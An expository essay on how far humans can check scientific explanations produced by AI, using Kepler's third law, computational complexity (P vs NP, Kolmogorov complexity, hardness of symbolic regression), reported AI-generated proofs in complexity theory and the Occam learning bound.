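# Whether humans can check scientific explanations generated by AI

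## What a check of an explanation can establish

A scientific explanation is a statement, formula, program or proof meant to show why something is so. Explanations range from very general ones, like Newton's theory of gravity, to narrow ones, like the suggestion that a particular gene causes a particular disease, which is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. People used to produce nearly all explanations, and other people checked them by redoing the calculation, running the experiment or looking for a hole in the argument. Now large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also propose mechanisms and write proofs, and more specialised AI programs search for formulas that match a table of measurements.

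Whether people can check all this, and how much work it would take, depends on what they mean by checking. A formula can pass one kind of check and fail another, so it helps to separate the kinds using an example simple enough to work through by hand.

### Five questions about one formula

Suppose a researcher gives an AI system a table listing each planet's semi-major axis, a (roughly its average distance from the Sun), in astronomical units, and the time it takes to orbit the Sun once, T, in years. For Earth, a = 1. The system returns T² = a³. This is Kepler's third law, which Kepler found on 15 May 1618 and published the following year, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

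Hossain, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection*, describe a program that found Kepler's third law from the distances and orbital periods of 13 planets and dwarf planets. The program evolves candidate formulas and favours short ones whose value stays close to 1 on the real data but not on random numbers. It tried 30,000 candidates for each formula it returned, and in a typical run about 30% of the returned formulas were Kepler's law in some arrangement. The computation took about a minute. Someone who did not already know the law would still have had to identify those formulas among the rest.

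A person who receives T² = a³ from such a program can ask:

- Clarity: is it clear what the formula claims?
- Derivation: does it follow from its premises?
- Fit: does it agree with the data already known?
- Prediction: does it agree with new data?
- Understanding: does a person understand why it holds?

Even here, making the claim clear takes some work. Someone has to specify the units, as *Kepler's third law*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, does. In days and kilometres, the two sides are far from equal. Someone also has to say whether the formula covers the planets in the table, everything that orbits the Sun, or anything that orbits anything. The same claim can also be written in different ways. Three of the formulas that Hossain and colleagues print are (a/T)/(T/a²), (a/T)²/a⁻¹ and a(a/T)², and it takes a line of algebra to see that each equals a³/T². Clarifying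 an explanation in prose takes more work. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes a routine for researchers who work with AI. Its first step is to identify the claim, because one fluent answer may mix a fact, a recommendation about method and a speculation.

For derivation the formula needs premises, and in 1618 nobody had them. The table alone will not do: six pairs of numbers do not entail anything about a seventh. Newton later supplied what was missing. *Networked Observatory for Virtual Astronomy (NOVA)* (2025), a paper on teaching astronomy, sets out the simple case of a light planet on a circular orbit. A star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m at distance R with a force GMm/R², where G is a constant of nature. The planet covers the circle, of length 2πR, in time T, and holding it on that circle takes a force of 4π²mR/T². Setting the two forces equal, m cancels and

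T² = (4π²/GM) R³.

For the Sun, in years and astronomical units, the factor in brackets has to be 1, because Earth has R = 1 and T = 1. Anyone with school algebra can check each of these steps. But the steps only establish that T² = a³ if Newton's laws hold, the orbit is a circle and the planet's mass is negligible. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) lists five premises for the more general case of two bodies circling a common centre, including one as basic as the relation between a frequency and a period. A correct derivation doesn't make any such premise more certain.

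Checking whether Kepler's third law fits the data takes only arithmetic. Jupiter's semi-major axis is about 5.20 astronomical units. The cube of 5.20 is 140.6, and the square root of that is 11.86, which is Jupiter's period in years. The distances and periods below come from UNLV's *Table* of solar-system bodies, and the third column gives the period calculated from the law.

| Body | a | T by the law | T as listed |
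|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.46 |
| Ceres | 2.767 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Uranus | 19.191 | 84.07 | 84.02 |
| Neptune | 30.069 | 164.88 | 164.79 |
| Pluto | 39.482 | 248.08 | 247.94 |

With one more digit in Jupiter's distance, the law gives 11.87 years, which is slightly too long. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and a fuller form of the law, which divides a³ by their combined mass, gives 11.86. Neither form accounts for the planets' pull on one another. So T² = a³ is not exactly true of Jupiter, but it is close enough for most purposes. A checker (the person or program that tests an explanation) who reports a good fit has always decided, knowingly or not, how large an error to accept.

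Prediction is a stricter test, because it requires held-out data, meaning observations that played no part in finding or choosing the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell held that a verified hypothesis must both account for the known facts and predict phenomena that nobody has yet observed. Kepler knew the first six bodies in the table. Astronomers found the other four between 1781 and 1930, and the law gives each of their periods to within a tenth of a percent. This is impressive for Kepler, but it would count for much less for the program of Hossain and colleagues, because its input already included the planets Kepler never knew. The formula T² = a³ fails for stars whose mass differs from the Sun's. A planet at a = 1 around a star with twice the Sun's mass takes about 0.71 years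 to complete an orbit, but the formula gives 1. Anyone who didn't specify at the outset where the formula applies has therefore made a false prediction.

Kepler did not think his laws fully explained planetary motion. McMullin (1998) writes in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)* that the laws were descriptive, and that Kepler, who insisted that astronomers find the causes of the motions, guessed at a force between Sun and planet that depends on distance, and at something like magnetism. A reader who has followed the derivation above understands the causes better than Kepler did. An outer planet takes longer to orbit because it has further to travel and because the Sun's weaker pull can only keep a slower planet in orbit.

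A system can predict accurately without helping anyone understand why its predictions hold. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned to forecast planetary orbits accurately. When the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. An astronomer who had only that network would have had excellent forecasts but no mechanism to explain them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) places such systems closer to Mayan astronomy, which used cycles to predict the sky without any explicit law, than to Newton. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but on any account it requires more than a list of correct positions.

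### Direct and delegated checks

A person can check an explanation by going through every step alone, by handing steps to an instrument or a program, or by relying on other people who say they have checked it. Most checks combine all three. A check depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a pass to show what people think it shows.

Hardly anyone directly checks everything an empirical claim rests on. In the Jupiter calculation, someone who multiplies 5.20 by itself on paper trusts their own arithmetic. If they use a calculator, they trust the calculator instead, which is probably an improvement, since people make mistakes more often than calculators do. Either way, the numbers 5.20 and 11.86 came from a table, so the trusted base also includes the person who compiled it, the astronomers who made the observations, and the methods they used to turn angles in the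 sky into distances.

Checking a law against a table of data can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. For planets of other stars, astronomers usually measure the period and then use Kepler's law to calculate the planet's distance from its star. A table of distances and periods made this way would agree with the law but would be no evidence for it.

How much a person has to take on trust differs a good deal from one program to another. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery by AI and unrelated to the astronomy course, treats a Lean check as effectively perfect relative to the formal statement. Laboratory tests and simulations of a new molecule, by contrast, can pass a bad candidate or reject a good one, and some hypotheses need years of experiment or instruments that do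 not exist yet. Even with Lean, somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the problem the mathematicians had in mind, as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, and that judgement belongs to the trusted base along with the software.

When we rely on other people's checks, we depend on their competence, their honesty, whether they actually looked, and whether they checked independently. If ten reviewers confirm the Jupiter sum using the same faulty table, they have all checked the multiplication, but none has checked the distance. Celik and Al-Hashimi similarly say that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. That seems right, at least where the models have learned from much the same text and could share a mistake.

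### How an idea arises and what supports it

Under a long-standing view in the philosophy of science, the merit of a hypothesis does not depend on how anyone came by it, so an explanation is not suspect merely because it came from a machine whose workings nobody can follow. Bacon and Newton had hoped for methods that would both produce knowledge and justify it. Huygens held instead that one tests a proposition by comparing its consequences with what one observes. As his approach spread in the nineteenth century, so did the view that a hypothesis's origin does not affect its merit. Whewell held that discovery begins with a "happy thought" for which there are no rules. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach introduced the names still used for the distinction, the context of discovery and the context of justification. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, says he wanted to separate the way theories actually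 develop from their rational reconstruction. Philosophers have argued ever since about exactly where to draw the line, and Reichenbach's own version was more complicated than the textbook one.

Kepler believed that geometry shines eternally in the mind of God, and he announced his third law in a book on the harmonies of the world. Nobody now accepts or rejects the law because of that belief. Duede and Friedman add, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, that scientists are notorious for not knowing how they reach their discoveries. The standard example is the chemist Kekulé, who is supposed to have dreamt the structure of benzene. If we rejected explanations because their origins can't be traced, we would have to reject a fair amount of human science too.

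Still, the origin of an idea matters when it affects how strong the evidence is. Neptune's period counts as a prediction only if whoever found the law had not seen it, and a language model trained on textbooks has seen Kepler's law itself. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave it data on pairs of stars that orbit each other, with distance, masses and period renamed as x, y, z and u. GPT-5 tried several kinds of formula but missed the right answer, the two-mass form of Kepler's law. The precaution was right, but one prompt to one model is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

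### Why checking has become the bottleneck

In that paper, Cornelio and colleagues mainly argue that generative AI produces hypotheses faster than scientists can verify them. They define verification as validating a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theoretical axioms or empirical data. Traditionally, they say, theory guided scientists to a modest number of hypotheses, which experiments then narrowed down. Generative AI has removed the limit on how many hypotheses can be produced, but many of them lack empirical support or any link to established theory. Domain experts still do much of the checking slowly and by hand, so more candidates don't lead to faster discovery, and a large number of plausible formulas may even slow the experts down. Cornelio and colleagues propose automating more of the verification.

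To show the harm poor checking can do, the paper cites cases such as that of Walter Adams, the astronomer whose 1924 claim to have confirmed a prediction of general relativity rested on flawed measurements and assumptions. Critics held the episode against Einstein's theory for decades. The examples are fair, but they come from human science, and the paper is a review that does not measure the backlog it describes. It gives good reason to expect a bottleneck, but evidence that one exists has to come from elsewhere.

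*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI across the research process, finds that systems are better at producing research outputs than at verifying them. AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent promise than human ideas when someone carries them out, and generated code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the cost of generating another hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physically testing it barely changes, unless someone pays for much new infrastructure. In the popular article *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright, one of Cornelio's co-authors, extends this argument to clinical trials and peer review.

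Experts with limited time must choose what to check, and they can err in two ways. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one may lose an important discovery, while every invalid candidate that gets through takes up hours of someone's time.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that the gap between proposing and verifying nearly disappears where an easy and exact test exists, as in parts of mathematics, but that in most other fields verification is the limiting step. Even in mathematics, such a test settles only some of the five questions. Celik and Al-Hashimi report a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that appeared in late 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent researchers reported that the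 code compiled within hours, but they expect that understanding it may take years.

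## Finding a short explanation versus checking one

It is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which is painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. If scientific explanations are like this, an AI system can do the long search and leave people the short check. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Its claim that checking is easy holds up fairly well, but nobody has proved the conjecture behind its claim that searching is hard.

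### A program that prints the data

The data can be written as a string of bits, x. In the simplest model, an explanation of x is a program of at most s bits that prints x and stops within t steps. For the planets, x would be the list of orbital periods, and the program would compute them from the distances using T² = a³. The law is slightly off for Neptune, so the program would also have to contain a few corrections to print the listed periods exactly.

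The limit on length matters because a program can print any string x just by containing it. Such a program is about as long as x and explains nothing. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs have 100 bits or less, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so almost none of those strings has an explanation that short.

Someone can check a proposed program by running it once and comparing its output with x, rejecting it if it hasn't stopped after t steps. Someone who has no program, and no idea where to look, has to try all of the roughly 2ˢ possible programs, running each for up to t steps.

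If s = 100 and t = 10⁹, a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, can do one check in a nanosecond. The search covers about 1.27 × 10³⁰ programs and takes 1.27 × 10³⁹ steps, or about 4 × 10¹³ years, which is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A million such machines would still need about 40 million years. Each extra bit doubles the search time but doesn't change the limit on a single check.

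| s (bits) | Programs to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, so most real theories would fall far below the last row of this table, though Kepler's law is near the top. Hossain and colleagues' program tried 30,000 candidates for each formula, which is slightly fewer than the number of 15-bit strings.

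Neither scientists like Kepler nor language models find explanations by trying every program. The calculation shows how much work a search takes without any insight, but not whether some cleverer method can always find the explanation faster.

### P, NP and Gödel's letter

Complexity theorists frame that question using two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, which is extra information that a checker can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time.

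*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is easy, since it only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

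The problem of explaining data has the same form. Given x, s and t, is there a program of at most s bits that prints x within t steps? The program is the certificate. The input has to include t as a row of t marks, because polynomial time is measured against the length of the input, and the numeral 1,000,000,000 has only ten digits. With t written as marks, running the program once takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

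Every problem in P is also in NP. If the two classes were equal, a searcher could build the program one bit at a time. The searcher would ask whether any suitable program begins with 0, keep the 0 if one does, and try 1 if none does, then do the same for the next bit. Each of these questions is in NP, so each would have a fast answer, and about a hundred questions would replace 10³⁰ trials.

Kurt Gödel asked a similar question about mathematical proofs fifteen years before anyone defined NP-completeness. In a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956, he imagined a machine that decides whether a given formula has a proof of length n. He wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow with n in the worst case. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician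 would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to think about the problem further. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible.

Most complexity theorists now doubt it, since a general method of that speed would make P equal to NP. Fortnow recalls the joke that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million dollars, because whoever found it could use it to solve the other six Millennium Prize Problems. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says this would work only if the formal proofs were not too long.

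Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the time a computation takes, which philosophers have often treated as a practical detail, bears on what it means to know something. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the next prime after that one" picks out exactly one number, but nobody would claim to know that number, because nobody has a fast way to get from the phrase to the digits. Similarly, a scientist's complete table of data determines which 100-bit programs print it, but the scientist may not know any of them.

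### Explanations without a time limit

The time limit t makes the problem finite. Without it, the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, or K(x).

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could, and that it was c bits long. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. That program needs c bits, plus a few more for the loop and for the number one million. If c is also near a million, a larger number, such as a trillion, takes only a few more bits to write. With a large enough number, the program is shorter than the shortest program that can print the same string, which is a contradiction.

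Exhaustive search doesn't solve this problem. A searcher can run all the short programs side by side and note which ones print x, finding shorter and shorter explanations. But some programs will still be running, and in general nobody can tell whether a running program will ever stop, so the searcher may well have the shortest explanation already without being able to know it.

K(x) also depends slightly on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate another using a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of the translator. Scientists usually search in narrower languages, such as sums of a fixed stock of patterns. There, the choice of language can greatly affect whether an explanation is short. *The Existential Theory of Research* (Majumdar, 2026) restates a known bound on how simple the same data can be in two such languages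 at once. For example, a 1,000-sample recording of a single click needs one term if the terms are instants, but 1,000 if they are pure tones.

### How hard the search provably is

Computer scientists have proved that several versions of the search for explanations are NP-hard. This means that a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm solves every case of these problems. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

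The oldest of these concerns sparse solutions. A scientist has measurements y and a table A of how much each possible cause contributes to each measurement, and wants the smallest set of causes that accounts for y exactly. Majumdar's paper cites the classical proof that finding this set is NP-hard. The paper's main theorem combines that result with two other known limits and adds no new hardness result.

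Hossain and colleagues' program does symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022) that the general problem is NP-hard. A very restricted case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the table has a single row, and the formula can only add entries from that row, with repeats allowed, to reach a target using at most a given number of terms. Finding the formula then means finding which entries add up to the target, which is a version of the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

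Shuichi Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) comes closest to the program model. The searcher gets example inputs with their correct labels and wants a short, fast program that labels them all correctly. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, even if the searcher will accept a program somewhat longer than the shortest. The proof uses randomised translations between problems, so a fast method would give fast randomised algorithms for NP. This task is arguably a better picture of science than printing a string, since the data cover only some cases and the program may do anything on the rest. Hirahara also proved that finding a short program to print a string is hard when some bits are left open, but he did not resolve the case in the model above, where every bit is fixed.

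All three results concern the worst case. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass studied typical cases in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Liu and Pass considered the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for more than a tiny share of random strings. That share may still be small, so an algorithm could be right most of the time.

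Encryption is a case where a short explanation is easy to check but hard to find. A stream cipher can turn a 256-bit key into a billion bits that look random. The cipher's program and the key together are a very short explanation of those bits, and anyone who has the key can check it immediately. Nobody has publicly shown that they can recover the key from the bits in a reasonable time. A general and efficient method for finding short explanations would break ciphers like this one. Basu and Sabin note that AI has not publicly demonstrated that it can break widely used encryption.

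### Claims that nothing shorter exists

Suppose an AI system returns a 100-bit program that prints x and claims that no shorter program does. A checker can confirm that the program prints x by running it. Finding a shorter program that also prints x would refute the second claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every shorter program, and there are about 2^100 of them.

Nobody knows a short certificate for claims of this kind in general. They belong to a class called co-NP, which contains the problems whose *no* answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and co-NP differ, but this too is unproved. If P equalled NP, the checker could test the claim by running the fast algorithm with s = 99 and seeing whether it found anything. P = NP would therefore help people check explanations as well as find them.

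Without a time limit, the problem is worse. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for every consistent formal theory of mathematics, there is some limit L such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above L, even though all but finitely many strings do. A person could have a string with no shorter explanation and be unable to prove that it has none, even with every proof the theory allows.

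This matters less in practice than it may seem. A checker can do the whole search for very short programs, which takes 13 days at 50 bits according to the table above. Scientists also usually need to know only whether a proposal is shorter than its rivals, which they can check by counting symbols. But when a system reports "the simplest law consistent with the data", a reader should take this to mean the simplest one it found. Even a short law that fits the data may be false.

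### How much the hardness results prove

An NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for solving it fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in a laboratory. Solvers for large logic puzzles work well on many industrial problems even though the general problem is NP-complete, and Fortnow says we are running out of real-world problems, apart from codebreaking, for which we would still need P = NP.

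Proofs are the most striking case. In 2022 Fortnow's "dream task" for AI was to fill in the details of his own informal proofs and verify them. He now admits he failed to imagine that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years. The models did this without the kind of general method Gödel had in mind, which is a reason to be cautious about using hardness results to predict what AI will be unable to discover.

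P might equal NP. Fortnow described the question as still open on 3 December 2026, and Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. A proof either way might not settle how hard it is to find explanations in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it is too slow to use even for n = 10. And if P ≠ NP, the particular explanation a scientist is looking for might still be easy to find.

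For a human checker, it matters more that a short explanation is easy to check than that it is hard to find. In the program model, checking takes little computation whether or not P equals NP.

However, this is only true when t is small. With t = 10²⁷, the machine above would need about 32 years for one check. Short theories can easily require this much computation. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but working out what it implies for all the planets over a billion years means calculating their pull on one another again and again in small steps. The equations of quantum mechanics are also short, but the known general methods for solving them exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. So a theory can be easy to read and easy to run for small cases, and still make predictions that experimenters can't compare with data because calculating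 them would take too much computation.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The P versus NP question is only whether hard problems take more than polynomial time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made a stronger conjecture about how much more. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule involves at most three switches and is satisfied if any one of them is in the position specified, for example if switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and the obvious method tries all 2ⁿ settings. Their conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is that for some fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the fraction of n in the exponent, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

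On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released a second refutation before the end of the month. Both contain an algorithm that counts the settings that obey every rule. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, a puzzle with a million switches would take about 2 to the power 706,000 steps instead of 2 to the power 1,000,000. That is a huge saving and still hopeless.

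*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3", and five of the eight possible settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where T is an adjustable number. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts with three valid settings and one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. That value and the line's slope, −2, give the count at T = 0, which is the original answer, 5. In large puzzles the line becomes a curve, and most of the work is finding enough values of T where the puzzle splits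 and calculating slopes there without too much computation.

OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof along with the ordinary one. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In late October, Dias and Lima described that review as under way and assumed the proofs were correct. Anthropic's paper also has a Lean development. Brunner and colleagues already treat both refutations as established and build on them.

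Neither algorithm makes finding a solution nearly as fast as checking one, because the running time is still far above any polynomial. Brunner and colleagues also show that the new algorithms are consistent with an older, weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. It rules out running times of the form 2^(n^(1−ε)) for 3-SAT, for every fixed ε > 0. Many results that researchers had derived from ETH follow from this conjecture instead, with slightly smaller exponents.

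The hidden constants are also enormous. Dias and Lima calculate that if OpenAI's constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also traced the actual constants through one of the proofs, which covers puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, and found that the required puzzle size was a number with over a billion binary digits. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would take significant further research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Models Achieve Major Scientific Breakthroughs*.

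*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a problem must be before the algorithm's proved bound beats the best earlier methods. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables (switches), even after some improvements to the algorithm. The preprint also gives a much lower figure, about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, based on a simplified model of the running time. In that model, no algorithm built on the same general plan as Anthropic's could gain anything on problems below that size. Majdoddin is the sole author and wrote the preprint with Anthropic's Claude models, so I would not rely on the exact numbers.

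The new algorithms would not speed up the search for a 100-bit program even if the constants were small. The standard way to use a 3-SAT algorithm for that search is to describe the program's run in switches and rules, and a run of a billion steps needs at least a billion switches. With a hidden constant of 1, the algorithm would then take about 2 to the power 670 million steps, while trying every program takes only 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

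### VP and VNP

A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate a polynomial. Consider a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products and differ only in the signs. A 13 × 13 table already gives more than six billion products, according to NDTV. There are shortcuts for calculating the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

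Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) defines VP and VNP using algebraic circuits. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and may reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and smallest circuit size are all bounded by a power of n. VNP contains the sums formed by taking a polynomial in VP and adding up its values over every way of setting some of its variables to 0 or 1. If m variables are set this way, the sum has 2ᵐ terms. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is in VNP. If the permanent were also in VP, the two classes would be equal (leaving aside number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same).

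Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, but only slightly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, Anthropic's bound for a table with 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows would be n³. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so there is still a vast gap between the proven minimum and the best known method.

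Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. Anthropic's had passed three independently written proof checkers by the time Root.cz reported on it, though the site found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. According to NDTV, Anthropic's own documentation says that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and that Lean confirms the formal statements but doesn't establish that they match everything in the paper. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* said that both proofs still needed independent analysis by experts. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), however, Aaronson says he now assumes that any proof directly from either company is correct unless he hears otherwise. That seems sensible given how many such proofs have come with Lean certificates, but it relies on the companies' record and is not a further check of these two papers.

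VP ≠ VNP doesn't prove that finding is harder than checking. It concerns algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, whereas the programs in P can use any operation a computer can. Computing the permanent is also closer to counting solutions than to finding one. Valiant showed that it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in NP, even for tables of zeros and ones. Researchers already knew that a somewhat stronger form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, but nobody knows how to prove P ≠ NP from VP ≠ VNP.

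Experts treat the result as modest evidence. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutations of ETH, and he raised it to 96% because of the November proofs. A day later he wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow, who had read the same results, told readers on 3 December not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

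## What agreement with data shows about a theory

Suppose an AI system has searched data on several thousand molecules, each labelled as soluble in water or not, and found a 100-bit rule that gets every label right. A chemist now wants to use the rule on molecules that nobody has tested. The rule may reflect something real about solubility, or it may be one of the many wrong rules that happen to fit these molecules. Under fairly strong assumptions, the chemist can calculate how many examples would make the second possibility unlikely.

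### The Occam bound

The calculation is named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, which people usually credit to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Blumer and three co-authors proved the original theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that anyone with a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations also has a fast method for learning to predict. For a finite set of rules, and a search that returns one with no errors on the data, it is enough to have

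m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of rules the search could have returned, and |H| is the number of rules in H. The chemist chooses ε, the largest share of future molecules the rule may get wrong, and δ, the acceptable risk of drawing a misleading sample. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε.

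Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* proves this as follows. A rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random molecule right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent molecules right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m molecules right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

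There are 2¹⁰⁰ rules of 100 bits, so ln|H| is about 69.3. If the chemist sets both ε and δ to 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6 and m is about 7,400. With only 460 examples, any particular bad rule would have at most about a 1% chance of surviving, but there are so many rules that more than 10²⁸ bad ones might survive.

Each extra bit in the rule adds about 69 to the number of examples needed. The computation required to search for the rule grows much faster, doubling with every bit. The rule must still be much shorter than the list of answers it accounts for, because a program that simply contains the data would predict nothing. The 100-bit rule reproduces 74 answers for every bit of its length.

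A wasteful notation makes rules longer than necessary, which increases the amount of data the bound requires. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi) avoids this by using Kolmogorov complexity instead of length in a particular notation.

Many scientific formulas contain constants that can take any value, which makes |H| infinite. Statisticians then use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the formulas can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. They can divide three corners of a square into two groups in any way, but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The formula sin(αx) has only one adjustable constant, α, but its VC dimension is infinite because, with the right choice of points and of α, it can produce any pattern of labels. A formula that looks simple can therefore come from a family that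 fits almost anything.

### Testing on held-out data

The chemist needs far fewer examples if she sets some molecules aside before the search begins and then tests the one rule the system returns on them. |H| is then 1, so its logarithm is zero and about 460 examples are enough. If the system returns 1,000 rules and the chemist tests them all on the same held-out molecules, about 1,150 are enough.

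| What the chemist tests | Number of rules, \|H\| | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever 100-bit rule the search finds to fit the same data | 2¹⁰⁰ | 7,400 |
| One rule fixed in advance | 1 | 460 |
| 1,000 rules fixed in advance | 1,000 | 1,150 |

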